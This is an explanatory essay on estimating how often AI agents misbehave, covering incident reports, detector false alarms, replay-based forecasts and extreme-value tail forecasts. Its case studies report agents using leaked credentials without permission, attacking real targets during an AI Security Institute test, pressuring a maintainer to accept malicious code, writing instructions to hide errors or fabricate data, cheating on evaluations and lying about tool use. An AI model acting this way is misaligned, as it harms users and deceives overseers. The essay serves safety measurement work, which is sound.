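Suppose a company plans to give a new AI agent 10,000 coding tasks a month and wants to know how often the agent will do something its users would strongly object to, such as uploading private data to an outside service. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a 2026 OpenAI model, did something of this kind in 0.251% of real coding tasks taken from OpenAI employees, or about one in 400. If the company assumes the same rate for its own agent, it should expect about 25 such events a month.

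But the company's tasks may differ from those of OpenAI's employees. Suppose agents misbehave in 1% of long tasks and 0.1% of short ones, and a sixth of the employees' tasks were long. The average rate is then 0.25%. If half of the company's tasks are long, its rate will be 0.55%, or 55 events a month. To make this adjustment, the estimator needs a separate rate for each type of task, which she cannot recover from a single average. For other differences, such as a new model or an extra safeguard, she must rely mostly on judgement.

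The choice of reference class can matter more than any of this arithmetic. Suppose the new agent's predecessor misbehaved in 3 of 1,000 similar tasks, while coding agents in general misbehaved in 200 of 400,000. The predecessor's rate is 0.3%, but with only three events the 95% range runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%. The general rate is 0.05%, with a range of about 0.04% to 0.06%. The second figure is much more precise, but it may be wrong for the new agent because most of those 400,000 tasks involved different models doing different work. Statistics cannot settle which class is right. An estimator should choose her classes before she sees the counts, since otherwise she can pick whichever gives the answer she wants. If two defensible classes give rates that differ sixfold, as here, that difference is a better guide to her uncertainty than either range.

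### What incident lists leave out

Lists of AI incidents record events but not the number of uses needed to calculate a base rate. The OECD runs a monitor that sorts news articles about AI into incidents and hazards. *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (OECD, 2026) covers real harm to users around the world, but it doesn't give the number of tasks the model completed without deleting anything. *OpenAI Deploys GPT-6 Astra Amid Cybersecurity Concerns* (OECD, 2026) is a hazard entry about the release of a model that could cause harm, although nobody had reported any. A count of entries therefore includes news stories about harm that has not happened.

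Companies' own disclosures are also a poor guide to how often such behaviour occurs. On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* and six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour from the previous six months. In one case, a model found an exposed access key in a public code repository and used it without permission. In another, agents that could not reach each other's files shared them through public websites. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's warning that the reports "shouldn't be considered reflective of how often misalignment occurs across our models."

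The way OpenAI selects cases supports that warning. According to IT-Online, the company prioritises new mechanisms, meaningful changes in known behaviour, and findings that challenge assumptions about safety. It might therefore publish a full report on a strange fault that happened once and nothing on a familiar one that recurs a thousand times a day. OpenAI also used to wait until it had several cases to publish together and now intends to publish sooner, so the number of reports may rise next year even if the models don't change.

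Reports also arrive late, so a count for the latest month will usually be too low. One of the six cases concerned an unreleased model that wrote stray instructions into its own working summaries, including one to ignore the developer's messages. Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI care au ridicat riscuri* dates the incident to 18 July and its discovery to 9 August, 22 days later. Another case was discovered 40 days after the training run ended, according to the dates in TRT Haber's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol'un hatalarını gizlemek için talimatlar yazdığını açıkladı*.

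Some incidents reach the public only because outsiders find them. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that researchers led by the Nightingale Collective found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI's agents on a dormant German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not disclosed the episode. The episode could count as one event or, if each unauthorised post is an event, as about 17,000. A rate estimate has to use the same unit for events as for exposure.

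Staff reports miss cases too. AiNews describes an automated monitor at OpenAI that reviewed tens of millions of coding sessions, caught every incident employees had reported and found others they had missed or not reported. If employees report a fraction r of all incidents, the true number is the reported number divided by r. But r is rarely known, and it probably varies with how alarming the behaviour looks.

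Searching mainly where misbehaviour is most likely creates the opposite bias. On its alignment blog, OpenAI describes a search for misbehaviour in conversations where the user's mood had worsened. These conversations were about twice as likely as others to contain violations of its rules for model behaviour. They are a good place to find problems, but a rate computed from them alone would be too high for conversations overall.

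### Two rates with a denominator

The September disclosures include two proper rates. During GPT-5.6 Sol's training, copies of the model passed on a summary when a task outgrew the model's working memory, and some wrote instructions in these summaries to hide mistakes from the user. One agent that could not find certain historical data proposed inventing plausible values and mentioning this only if the user asked. Mediafax reports that OpenAI detected this behaviour in 2.15% of the monitored summaries from GPT-5.6 Sol's training and in 0.27% of those from the training of GPT-6 Astra, its successor as flagship.

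These rates are for one behaviour in training, so they don't conflict with OpenAI's statement that the six reports don't show overall frequency. Neither is a rate per task or per user. If a long task produces ten summaries and each has an independent 2.15% chance of containing such an instruction, about 20% of tasks will contain at least one. If the bad summaries all occur together in a few tasks, the share could be as low as 2.15%. Choosing between these figures would require the number of affected tasks.

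A base rate for AI can also go out of date quickly. An estimate for Astra that used GPT-5.6 Sol as the reference class would have been wrong by a factor of eight. TRT Haber reports OpenAI's explanation that misleading answers had earned higher rewards in training. If so, the rate depends on how each model is trained and could rise again.

The case of the stray instructions has no such denominator. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries and called the behaviour extremely rare. The rate would be 0.27% if it had searched 10,000 summaries, the same as Astra's rate for hiding mistakes, but only 0.00027% if it had searched ten million.

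Even a monitoring rate with a denominator needs careful interpretation. In a post on how it measures alignment, OpenAI notes that changes in users and tasks make models hard to compare, that monitors may miss misbehaviour, and that safeguards that block an action also hide what the model would have done without them.

### Ten runs out of 122

A test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, provides both a complete count of incidents and the total number of runs. In late July 2026, its staff were giving AI agents a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* records that in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to press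 the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. A standard 95% range for such a share is the Wilson interval, which contains every true rate that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the observed one. For an observed share x in n runs, with z = 1.96, its limits are

[x + z²/2n ± z√(x(1 − x)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n).

With x = 0.082 and n = 122, the interval runs from about 4.5% to 14.4%. Its lower limit cannot fall below zero when events are few, as it can with simpler formulas.

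The interval assumes 122 independent runs with the same underlying rate, and neither assumption holds. AISI tested seven models, and the average of 8% doesn't describe their separate results well. Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for nine of the ten runs, an observed rate of 21% over 43 attempts. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, a rate of 3% over 35 attempts. The remaining five models had no such runs in 44 attempts, so the rule of three puts their combined rate below about 7%.

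The runs also influenced one another. One agent left public messages with instructions for using accounts and files it had created, and later agents found and used them. If this dependence made the 122 runs only as informative as 40 independent runs, the range would widen to about 3% to 21%. AISI counted 19 separate actions in the ten runs, but most were part of a single sustained effort by one agent. Dividing 19 by 122 gives an average of 0.16 actions per run, not a 16% probability that a run contains such an action.

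Applying the rate to ordinary use is harder still. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking, given the agents open internet access, and not told them to avoid real targets or social engineering. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge without leaving the intended scope, though some agents misbehaved even with correct instructions. Software developer Simon Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with internet access and no filters attacked real targets. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely the behaviour is elsewhere.

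Adjusting for these differences requires knowing how much each one contributed. Suppose the filters would have stopped 90% of the runs in which an agent misbehaved, and ordinary tasks give an agent a reason to attack something only a tenth as often. The rate would then fall from 8% to 0.08%, but both factors are guesses, and each could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. Repeating the challenge with the filters on and the prompts corrected would be more informative. The 10 runs do show that the behaviour is possible, and that it was common enough in this setting to appear within about a hundred attempts.

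METR (2026), a research group that tests AI models, also found that its results depended on the set-up. It detected a higher rate of cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software, and its measure of the model's ability depended heavily on how it detected and treated that cheating.

### When most alarms are false

The discussion so far has treated every flagged event as real. But developers have millions of conversations to check, so they rely on automatic detectors, usually other language models, which make mistakes. A few false positives hardly affect the estimate for a common behaviour, but they can outnumber the real events many times over when the behaviour is rare.

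Suppose a behaviour occurs once in 100,000 uses, and a detector catches every case but also flags 0.1% of innocent uses. Among a million uses there are 10 real events and about 1,000 false alarms, so 99% of the flags are false. The same detector does well when the behaviour is common:

| True rate | Real events per million uses | False alarms | Share of flags that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 990 | 9% |
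| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 999 | 50% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 91% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 1,000 | 99% |

An estimator who knows the detector's error rates can correct for them. Let p be the true rate, s the share of real events that the detector catches, and f the share of innocent uses that it wrongly flags. The share of all uses that it flags is then

q = sp + f(1 − p),

which rearranges to

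p = (q − f) / (s − f).

Epidemiologists use the same correction, called the Rogan–Gladen estimator, to work out how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test. In the example, q is 0.101%, f is 0.1% and s is 1, so the formula gives one in 100,000.

The correction works only if the estimator knows f very accurately. If f is 0.1% but she believes it is 0.09%, she estimates the true rate as 11 in 100,000, eleven times too high. If she believes it is 0.11%, her estimate is negative. To measure f with a standard error of half the true rate, she would have to run the detector on about 40 million uses known to contain no real events. Even if she knew f exactly, the number of false alarms in a million uses would typically vary by about 32 either way, three times the number of real events.

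A better method for rare behaviour is to have people, or a slower, more careful model, check every flag. In the example, reviewers would read about 1,010 flagged cases and confirm 10, which removes the false alarms from the estimate. The rate is the number confirmed, divided by the number of uses and by s, the share of real cases the detector catches. Reviewers can estimate s by planting known examples and counting how many the detector flags. If it flags 60%, the 10 confirmed events imply about 17 real ones. But planted examples may be easier to spot than real ones, and reading unflagged conversations at random won't reveal much either, because the behaviour is too rare.

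The same arithmetic can change a comparison between models. If the monitor behind OpenAI's two rates had a false-alarm rate of 0.1% and missed nothing, the corrected rates would be about 2.05% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.17% for Astra. The correction lowers Sol's rate only slightly but Astra's by more than a third, so the gap grows from eightfold to twelvefold.

### Replaying real conversations with a new model

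Incidents and monitoring describe models already in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI researchers Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) estimate rates for a new model before its release by replaying old conversations with it. They take users' conversations with the current model, choose a user's message at random in each, and delete everything after it. The new model then replies to the remaining text, which they call the prefix. An automated audit searches the replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed, and a grader, another language model with fixed instructions, checks each reply for the kinds already on the list. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers run the same grader on real traffic and compare the results with the forecast.

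In terms of the four steps, the reference class is recent use of the predecessor, and the replay adjusts for the largest known difference, the change of model. The exposure is the number of replies.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, about 700,000 with GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 with each of three other models in the GPT-5 series. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. The researchers left out business accounts, coding sessions, temporary chats and conversations with attached files, so their rates apply only to the remaining traffic. Of the 20 categories of behaviour they tracked, 11 concern harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and 9 concern misaligned conduct, such as lying about a tool's results or falsely claiming to have finished a task.

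The team registered its forecasts and statistical tests for GPT-5.4 in advance. It filed the first forecasts in March 2026, before the release, and revised them in April after making the simulation more realistic. The model was in use by then, but nobody on the team looked at the real rates until the day after the revision. The team analysed the earlier models in retrospect.

The forecasts had two baselines. One was OpenAI's existing set of "challenging prompts", real requests that had made earlier models misbehave. The other was the simplest base rate, the assumption that the new model will misbehave as often as the last one did.

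### How accurate the forecasts were

The simulation was good at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Among the 13 harmful-content categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it got the direction right in 12 (92%), compared with 7 (54%) for the challenging prompts. Its accuracy over all 20 categories was 84%.

The comparison somewhat overstates the simulation's advantage. Three of the challenging prompts' six misses concern extremism, where no model gave an unsafe answer to any prompt. The test therefore predicted no change, which the researchers counted as wrong. Without those three cases, the simulation scores 9 of 10 and the challenging prompts score 7 of 10. Still, the ties at zero point to a weakness of small test sets, since a behaviour that occurs a few times in 100,000 replies may never appear in them.

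Williams and colleagues also compared the forecast rates with the real ones for 60 pairs of category and model, and found a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the real rate. Some categories are a hundred times as common as others, so any method that separates the common from the rare will produce a high correlation. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published figures give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for using GPT-5.2's rates as the forecast.

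The formal test came to the same conclusion. The team scored each forecast p against the K cases that turned up among N real replies, using

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N,

which is low when the forecast made the observed count likely. The simulation scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but on average it was no better, and the p-value was 0.66. The table gives some of the rates behind this result, per 100,000 replies:

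| Category | Rate for GPT-5.2 | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Real rate for GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |

The score gives most weight to common behaviour. The simulation underestimated extremism by a factor of 3.5 and fabricated facts by a factor of 2.5, yet the second error counted about 40 times as much against it. An operator who fears the rare categories most would want a different score. The result also depended on catching a clerical mistake. The team had first recorded GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the rival forecast look much worse than it was. Before the correction, the p-value was 0.20.

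The simulation did better than the challenging prompts in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). The researchers found and fixed an error in the challenging-prompt method after seeing the real rates, so they don't treat the result as confirmation.

The paper partly attributes the simulation's weak showing against the previous model's rate to the similarity of GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.2. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. But the first group favours the simulation by construction, because it contains only categories where the previous rate was wrong by at least that factor, and nobody knows before release which categories those will be.

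The other part of their explanation is that the simulation has a fixed bias. If it is wrong by the same factor for both models, an estimator can correct for this by applying the simulated change to the old model's real rate. For harassment, the simulation gave 37.6 per 100,000 for GPT-5.2 and 36.5 for GPT-5.4, a fall of 3%. GPT-5.2's real rate was 56.0, so the adjusted forecast for GPT-5.4 is about 54, much closer to the real 63.4 than the raw 36.5. The adjustment also helps for hate, raising the forecast from 25 to 31 against a real rate of 39, but it makes the forecast for sexual content worse. The method was not preregistered, and a few categories are not enough to establish it, but it does use both the simulation and the old model's real rate.

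### The 21-fold miss

The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. GPT-5.2's rate of 11.0 would have been a closer estimate.

A forecast can be wrong because users have changed what they ask, or because the simulation doesn't reproduce the conditions in which the model really works. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on GPT-5.4's own conversations after release. Let A be the original forecast, made with GPT-5.2's conversations, B the rate in this second replay, and C the real rate. Then

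A/C = (A/B) × (B/C).

A and B differ only in the conversations, and B and C differ only in the environment. The two errors can partly cancel if they have opposite signs.

The environment caused most of the largest errors, including calculator hacking. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live service, and they say they have since fixed it. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulation but can't control what users ask. However, the estimate comes from one release of a fairly similar model, and a new product could change the conversations much more.

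The conversations also vary over time. For categories in the middle of the range, the rate varied more from week to week under one model than between successive models. Changes to the system's standing instructions may explain some of the weekly variation. The researchers sampled from a long period to get broad coverage, but now think the most recent conversations might have given better forecasts.

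The graders are another source of error. The team had validated them, but it reports the flagged rates without correcting for false alarms. If the extremism grader wrongly flagged 3 replies in 100,000, most of the 4.6 per 100,000 it flagged for GPT-5.4 would be false alarms. The forecast could still look accurate, because false alarms would raise the measured rate both before and after release.

### Behaviour nobody had listed

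The team also tested whether GPT-5.4 had introduced any new kind of misaligned behaviour at a rate above about 0.003%. They used an automated audit to search about 700,000 real conversations for misaligned behaviour outside the 20 categories. They assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and that there were at most ten new kinds.

A behaviour with a true rate of 0.00286% should occur in about 20 of 700,000 conversations, and the chance that it occurs in fewer than ten is 0.5%. If there are ten such behaviours, the chance that at least one occurs in fewer than ten conversations is at most 5% (10 × 0.5%). The audit found no new kind of behaviour, which under these assumptions rules out with 95% confidence any that has a rate above 0.00286%.

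The threshold is about seven times higher than the rule of three would give for the same number of conversations, because the team did not assume that the audit could spot a new behaviour from a single example. They still made the strong assumption that it would always detect a behaviour once there were ten examples among 700,000 conversations. The only evidence for this is calculator hacking, which first appeared with GPT-5.1 and which the audit would have found in a simulation of that model before release. But calculator hacking was relatively common, and the researchers call this only limited evidence. A new behaviour within the threshold could also still do a lot of harm, since a service that handles 20 million conversations a day could have up to 570 cases of it each day.

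### Realism, tools and public data

Replayed conversations should reduce evaluation awareness, since they contain fewer signs of a test. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to judge whether records of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classed at least 98.9% of the records from every group of traditional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. Its written reasoning mentioned being in a test of its alignment in 0.018% of real conversations, compared with 1.2% to 26.8% of samples from traditional alignment tests. On all their measures, the replays were within a factor of 2.6 of real use. However, the experiment replayed conversations from GPT-5.2's own deployment, so it did not cover the situation in a forecast, where a new model continues from another model's replies.

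Agents that use tools are harder to replay because nobody can restore every outside system to its earlier state, and a coding agent may make hundreds of tool calls that read or change files. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems would also risk causing the harm being forecast. The team therefore used another language model to simulate the tools' responses. They tested this on about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees, giving the simulating model the original session, a copy of the code from the same moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

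In the realism test, a GPT-5.4 judge compared a real and a simulated continuation and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time for simulations made without the extra information and 49.5% of the time for those made with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a stronger model may notice flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. OpenAI later made the same point, noting that inconsistent tool responses can reveal a simulation even when the task comes from real use. A correct forecast of how often agents misbehave would also be stronger evidence than a judge's failure to tell the versions apart.

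Outside researchers have no access to OpenAI's conversations, so the team used WildChat as a substitute. WildChat is a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, in which users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for sharing their chats. The team replayed 100,000 conversations for each of three models. The forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's full reasoning. When the graders worked without it, the average error for misaligned conduct rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though this difference could be due to chance.

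A companion study of five models and 19 categories, published on OpenAI's alignment blog, gives estimates from WildChat for rates as low as 0.001%. At that rate, a sample of 100,000 conversations would contain about one case. The 95% range around a count of one is about 0.03 to 5.6, so the true rate could be 40 times lower or more than five times higher. The age of the conversations adds further uncertainty.

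Private data can also miss the rarest failures, though they can reveal rarer ones than public data can. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations. A replay of one million would have less than a 10% chance of containing it. If the failure depends on a tool or ability that the old model lacked, the old conversations may never lead to it, however many the developer replays.

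## Extrapolating from the most extreme cases observed

If a team runs *n* tests and records only whether each passed or failed, it can learn little about failures much rarer than 1 in *n*. It can sometimes learn more by measuring how close each test came to failing. The team can then use extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to extend the pattern among the worst near-misses to worse cases it hasn't seen. Hydrologists use the same method to estimate the height of a once-in-100-years flood from a much shorter record.

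### Why extremes follow a few patterns

Suppose an engineer times every request to a web service and notes the slowest in each batch. If the times are independent and each is below x with probability F(x), the slowest of n requests is below x with probability F(x)ⁿ. Take the simple case in which a share e^(−x) of requests takes longer than x seconds. The chance that the slowest of n takes less than x + ln n seconds is

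(1 − e^(−x)/n)ⁿ ≈ e^(−e^(−x)) for large n.

The right-hand side does not contain n. Larger batches have slower maxima, but the maxima scatter in the same pattern, called the Gumbel distribution.

For most distributions, the maximum of a large sample follows one of three patterns. The slowest of a million requests is also the slowest of 1,000 batch maxima, if each batch contains 1,000 requests. So if the distribution of the maximum settles into a fixed shape as samples grow, the maximum of several draws from that shape must have the same shape, apart from a shift or a stretch. Only three families of curves meet this condition. The Gumbel family covers tails that thin out roughly exponentially, the Fréchet family covers heavier tails, and the reversed Weibull family covers values with a fixed upper limit.

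A related result describes all the values above a high threshold, rather than just the maximum. Among them, the share that exceeds the threshold by more than y is approximately

(1 + ξy/σ)^(−1/ξ), or e^(−y/σ) when ξ = 0,

where σ sets the spread and ξ the shape of the tail. When ξ is zero, each tenfold drop in frequency adds the same amount to the value. When ξ is positive, the additions keep growing, and when it is negative, they shrink towards a ceiling.

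These results require independent draws from a single distribution with a reasonably regular tail, and a threshold high enough for the limiting pattern to hold. The threshold causes the most trouble, because the theory gives no general figure for how high it must be.

### From near-misses to a forecast

For a language model, the near-miss can be a query's elicitation probability p. A model may refuse a dangerous request in every test and still have a one in 10,000 chance of complying with it. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest of these probabilities in a small evaluation to forecast the highest in a much larger deployment. Their method has four steps:

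1. Draw m queries from the distribution expected in use, and measure p for each.
2. Convert each p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p). A p of one in a million gives −2.6, and a p of one half gives 0.4.
3. Rank the scores and estimate S, the share of all queries that score at least as high, for each of the top ten. For the i-th highest, S is about i/(m + 1). Fit a straight line, ln S = aψ + b, to these ten points.
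4. Set S to 1/n for a deployment of n queries, solve for ψ = −(ln n + b)/a, and convert back with p = e^(−e^(−ψ)).

The double logarithm maps probabilities between 0 and 1 onto the whole number line, so the straight line never predicts a probability above 1. A straight line in ψ also means that −ln p shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Jones and colleagues motivate this by analogy with language model training, where the average loss falls as a power of the amount of computation. They suggest that picking the worst of n queries resembles n steps of optimisation. This analogy is a reason to try the Gumbel form but does not prove that it holds, since the general theory also allows the other two forms.

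Suppose an evaluation of 1,000 queries finds that −ln p is 16 at the top 1% of queries and 12 at the top 0.1%, so that p is about one in 9 million and 6 in a million respectively. This is a fall of a quarter in −ln p, and the same proportional fall should recur with each tenfold increase in the number of queries, giving 9 for the top query in 10,000 and 6.75 for the top query in 100,000. The forecast of p for the worst of 100,000 queries is then e^(−6.75), or about 0.0012. That query would produce the harmful answer about once in 850 attempts, a far higher rate than that of any query in the evaluation.

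The forecast depends heavily on the ratio, which ten points determine only roughly. The table starts from 12 at the top 0.1% and applies three ratios:

| Ratio per tenfold increase | Worst p in 100,000 queries | Worst p in 10 million queries | One query in how many has p above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.0028 | 0.056 | 40 million |
| 0.75 | 0.0012 | 0.022 | 550 million |
| 0.80 | 0.0005 | 0.007 | 25 billion |

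The first two forecasts vary by a factor of six to eight, but the last varies by a factor of about 600. When the line is shallow, a small change in slope greatly changes where it reaches a fixed level.

### Three measures of risk

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities from the fitted line. The first, worst-query risk, is the highest p among the n queries in a deployment. It depends partly on luck, because even if one query in 100,000 exceeds a given level of p on average, a set of 100,000 queries has a 37% chance of containing none that do.

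The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose p exceeds a chosen threshold, such as 10%. This measure is useful for behaviour that matters when a query triggers it routinely.

The aggregate risk is the chance that at least one harmful answer appears when the model answers each query once:

1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

In the example, with the ratio at 0.75, the average p over all queries is about 9 in 100 million, and about nine-tenths of that average comes from queries rarer than one in 1,000. An evaluation of 1,000 queries would probably miss most of the risk even if it measured every p perfectly. Over 10 million queries, the chance of at least one harmful answer is about 60%, although the worst query would probably produce the harmful answer only about 2% of the time.

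### How well the forecasts did

The main experiments used requests for help with ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological hazards. A version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without the usual refusals wrote 100,000 queries for each. Jones and colleagues computed the probability that the tested model would answer with one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model and no sampling. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base model behind each, and used evaluations of 100 to 1,000 queries to make forecasts for deployments of 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

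The comparison method was a normal distribution fitted to all the scores, which amounts to a log-normal distribution for −ln p. In that fit, the many ordinary queries determine the tail. The average error in the worst-query risk was 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50) for the line through the top ten and 2.4 (a factor of about 250) for the log-normal fit. The line underestimated the risk in 34% of cases and the log-normal fit in 72%, so the line erred on the safe side more often.

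An average error of fiftyfold is large, but it partly reflects a minority of very bad forecasts. Jones and colleagues report that 72% of the line's forecasts were within a factor of ten. If this covers the same forecasts as the average error, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. Larger evaluations reduced the error. For deployments of 10,000 queries, the average fell from 2.2 orders of magnitude with 100 evaluation queries to 1.3 with 1,000.

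The line's advantage over the log-normal fit was greater for behaviour frequency, where its average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude, compared with 3.7 for the log-normal fit. This test used the probability of a revealing keyword, given the words before it. The difference fits the pattern in the table above, where modest errors in the slope led to huge errors in frequency. For aggregate risk, forecasts from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 orders of magnitude with the line and 2.5 with the log-normal fit.

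A model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings, and a fixed sentence covers only one of them. Jones and colleagues therefore also sampled 100 to 500 answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku to each of 10,000 queries and counted those that contained the keyword anywhere. The line's forecasts of worst-query risk were off by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 3 for using the highest p seen in the evaluation. When the worst query's p exceeded 50% in deployment but not in the evaluation, the line predicted this 75% of the time. But the deployments had only 1,000 to 10,000 queries, and 100 answers per query are too few to reliably detect a p much below 1%. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead apply extreme value theory to sampled estimates of each query's chance of producing any harmful answer.

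### Power-seeking and red-teaming

Jones and colleagues also tested the method without hostile users. They generated about 100,000 system prompts, the standing instructions that set a model up for a job such as sales or medical advice. Under these prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 107 two-option questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Here p was the probability that the model chose the misaligned option.

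The line's forecasts of the highest p were off by a factor of about 1.15 on average, and the log-normal fit's forecasts by about 1.3. These errors rose to about 1.5 and 1.9 when no prompt in the evaluation had pushed p above 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast. Neither method was clearly better at forecasting summary scores over sets of ten questions. Both were much less accurate at forecasting how many system prompts would push p above 50%. The line was off by about one order of magnitude and the log-normal fit by about four orders of magnitude. Answers to two-option questions may also be a poor guide to what a model does when it acts freely.

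In another experiment, a red team, which attacks a model to find its weaknesses, had to choose between spending a fixed budget on many queries written by the cheaper Haiku model or fewer written by Sonnet. Choosing based on the forecasts was right in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that won more often. This rose to 79% when the two options differed by more than a factor of 100. The forecasts also tended to be too high, and the error grew the further they extrapolated.

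All of these models date from 2024, and none was a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before answering. The probability that a reasoning model produces a fixed final sentence would have to be averaged over many possible chains, so this low-compute way of measuring p would not work directly.

### A later test of the method

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the method on real users' prompts from WildChat that moderation software had marked as toxic. It measured the probability that a reply would begin with an offensive word, using eleven models ranging from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. The forecast was too low for every model. The real maximum probability was typically 5 to 246 times the prediction at the deployment size where each model's forecast was worst.

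Those figures are for the worst deployment size for each model, so they probably overstate the error in ordinary use. The evaluation sets also contained only 44 prompts, so the ten points on the line covered nearly the top quarter of the prompts, which is too large a share to count as a tail. When the two researchers used 5,000 prompts to forecast other scores on WildChat, such as reply length and rated toxicity, the forecast was too high on average for four of five scores.

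Their analysis splits the error into three main parts. One comes from fitting the line to only a few points, which introduces both noise and bias. The highest score in a sample of 1,000 is rarer, on average, than the one in 1,001 it is assigned, so the fitted line tends to climb too fast. In the worked example, this bias would make a forecast for 10,000 queries about twice as high as it should be. It may also help explain why Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated.

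The second part is curvature, which makes the forecast too low if the tail is heavier than exponential and too high if it is lighter. The third part comes from kinds of query that are missing from the evaluation. Suppose one query in 50,000 is of an unusually dangerous kind. An evaluation of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing none, while a deployment of 100,000 has an 86% chance of containing at least one. If the evaluation contains none, the line describes only the common queries, and a better fitting method would not help.

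Schwarzer and Niekum respond by fine-tuning the model so that a line through its highest evaluation scores predicts its highest deployment scores. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, this cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60 and also made leaks much rarer. The first attempt on real toxic prompts failed because the trained models' replies collapsed, mostly into asterisks. A gentler version kept replies normal and cut the error by a factor of about three. The researchers acknowledge that a model trained against a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer.

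### Ten points and the shape of a tail

The straight line assumes that ξ is zero on the scale of ψ, and ten points are too few to check this. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) uses a standard formula in which the error in an estimate of ξ is about (1 + ξ)/√k, where k is the number of values above the threshold. If the true ξ is zero, the error with ten values is about 0.3, though the formula is only rough for so few.

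An error of that size can greatly change the estimate. If the worked example's value at the top 1% and the spread σ just above it stay fixed, the worst of 100,000 queries has a p of about 0.0012 when ξ is 0, 0.41 when ξ is 0.3 and 0.000015 when ξ is −0.3. The evaluation data would look much the same in all three cases, with −ln p at the top 0.1% equal to 12, 10.6 and 13 respectively.

Zhou's experiments show that estimates of ξ from small samples can mislead. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's inputs seemed to raise the ξ of its toxicity scores by 0.28, and the fit passed a standard test. With 30,000 prompts, the difference shrank to 0.009. He calculates that distinguishing two models whose ξ differs by 0.1 requires at least 1,570 values above the threshold for each model.

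One of his results mildly supports Jones and colleagues. The toxicity scores seemed to have heavy tails, with ξ around 1, but only because the scores were compressed near their upper limit of 1. After a logarithmic transformation that removed the limit, ξ was between −0.18 and 0 for all four models. Tails near the Gumbel form may therefore be common on such scales, but the evidence comes from one toxicity benchmark, and his transformation differed from the one Jones and colleagues used.

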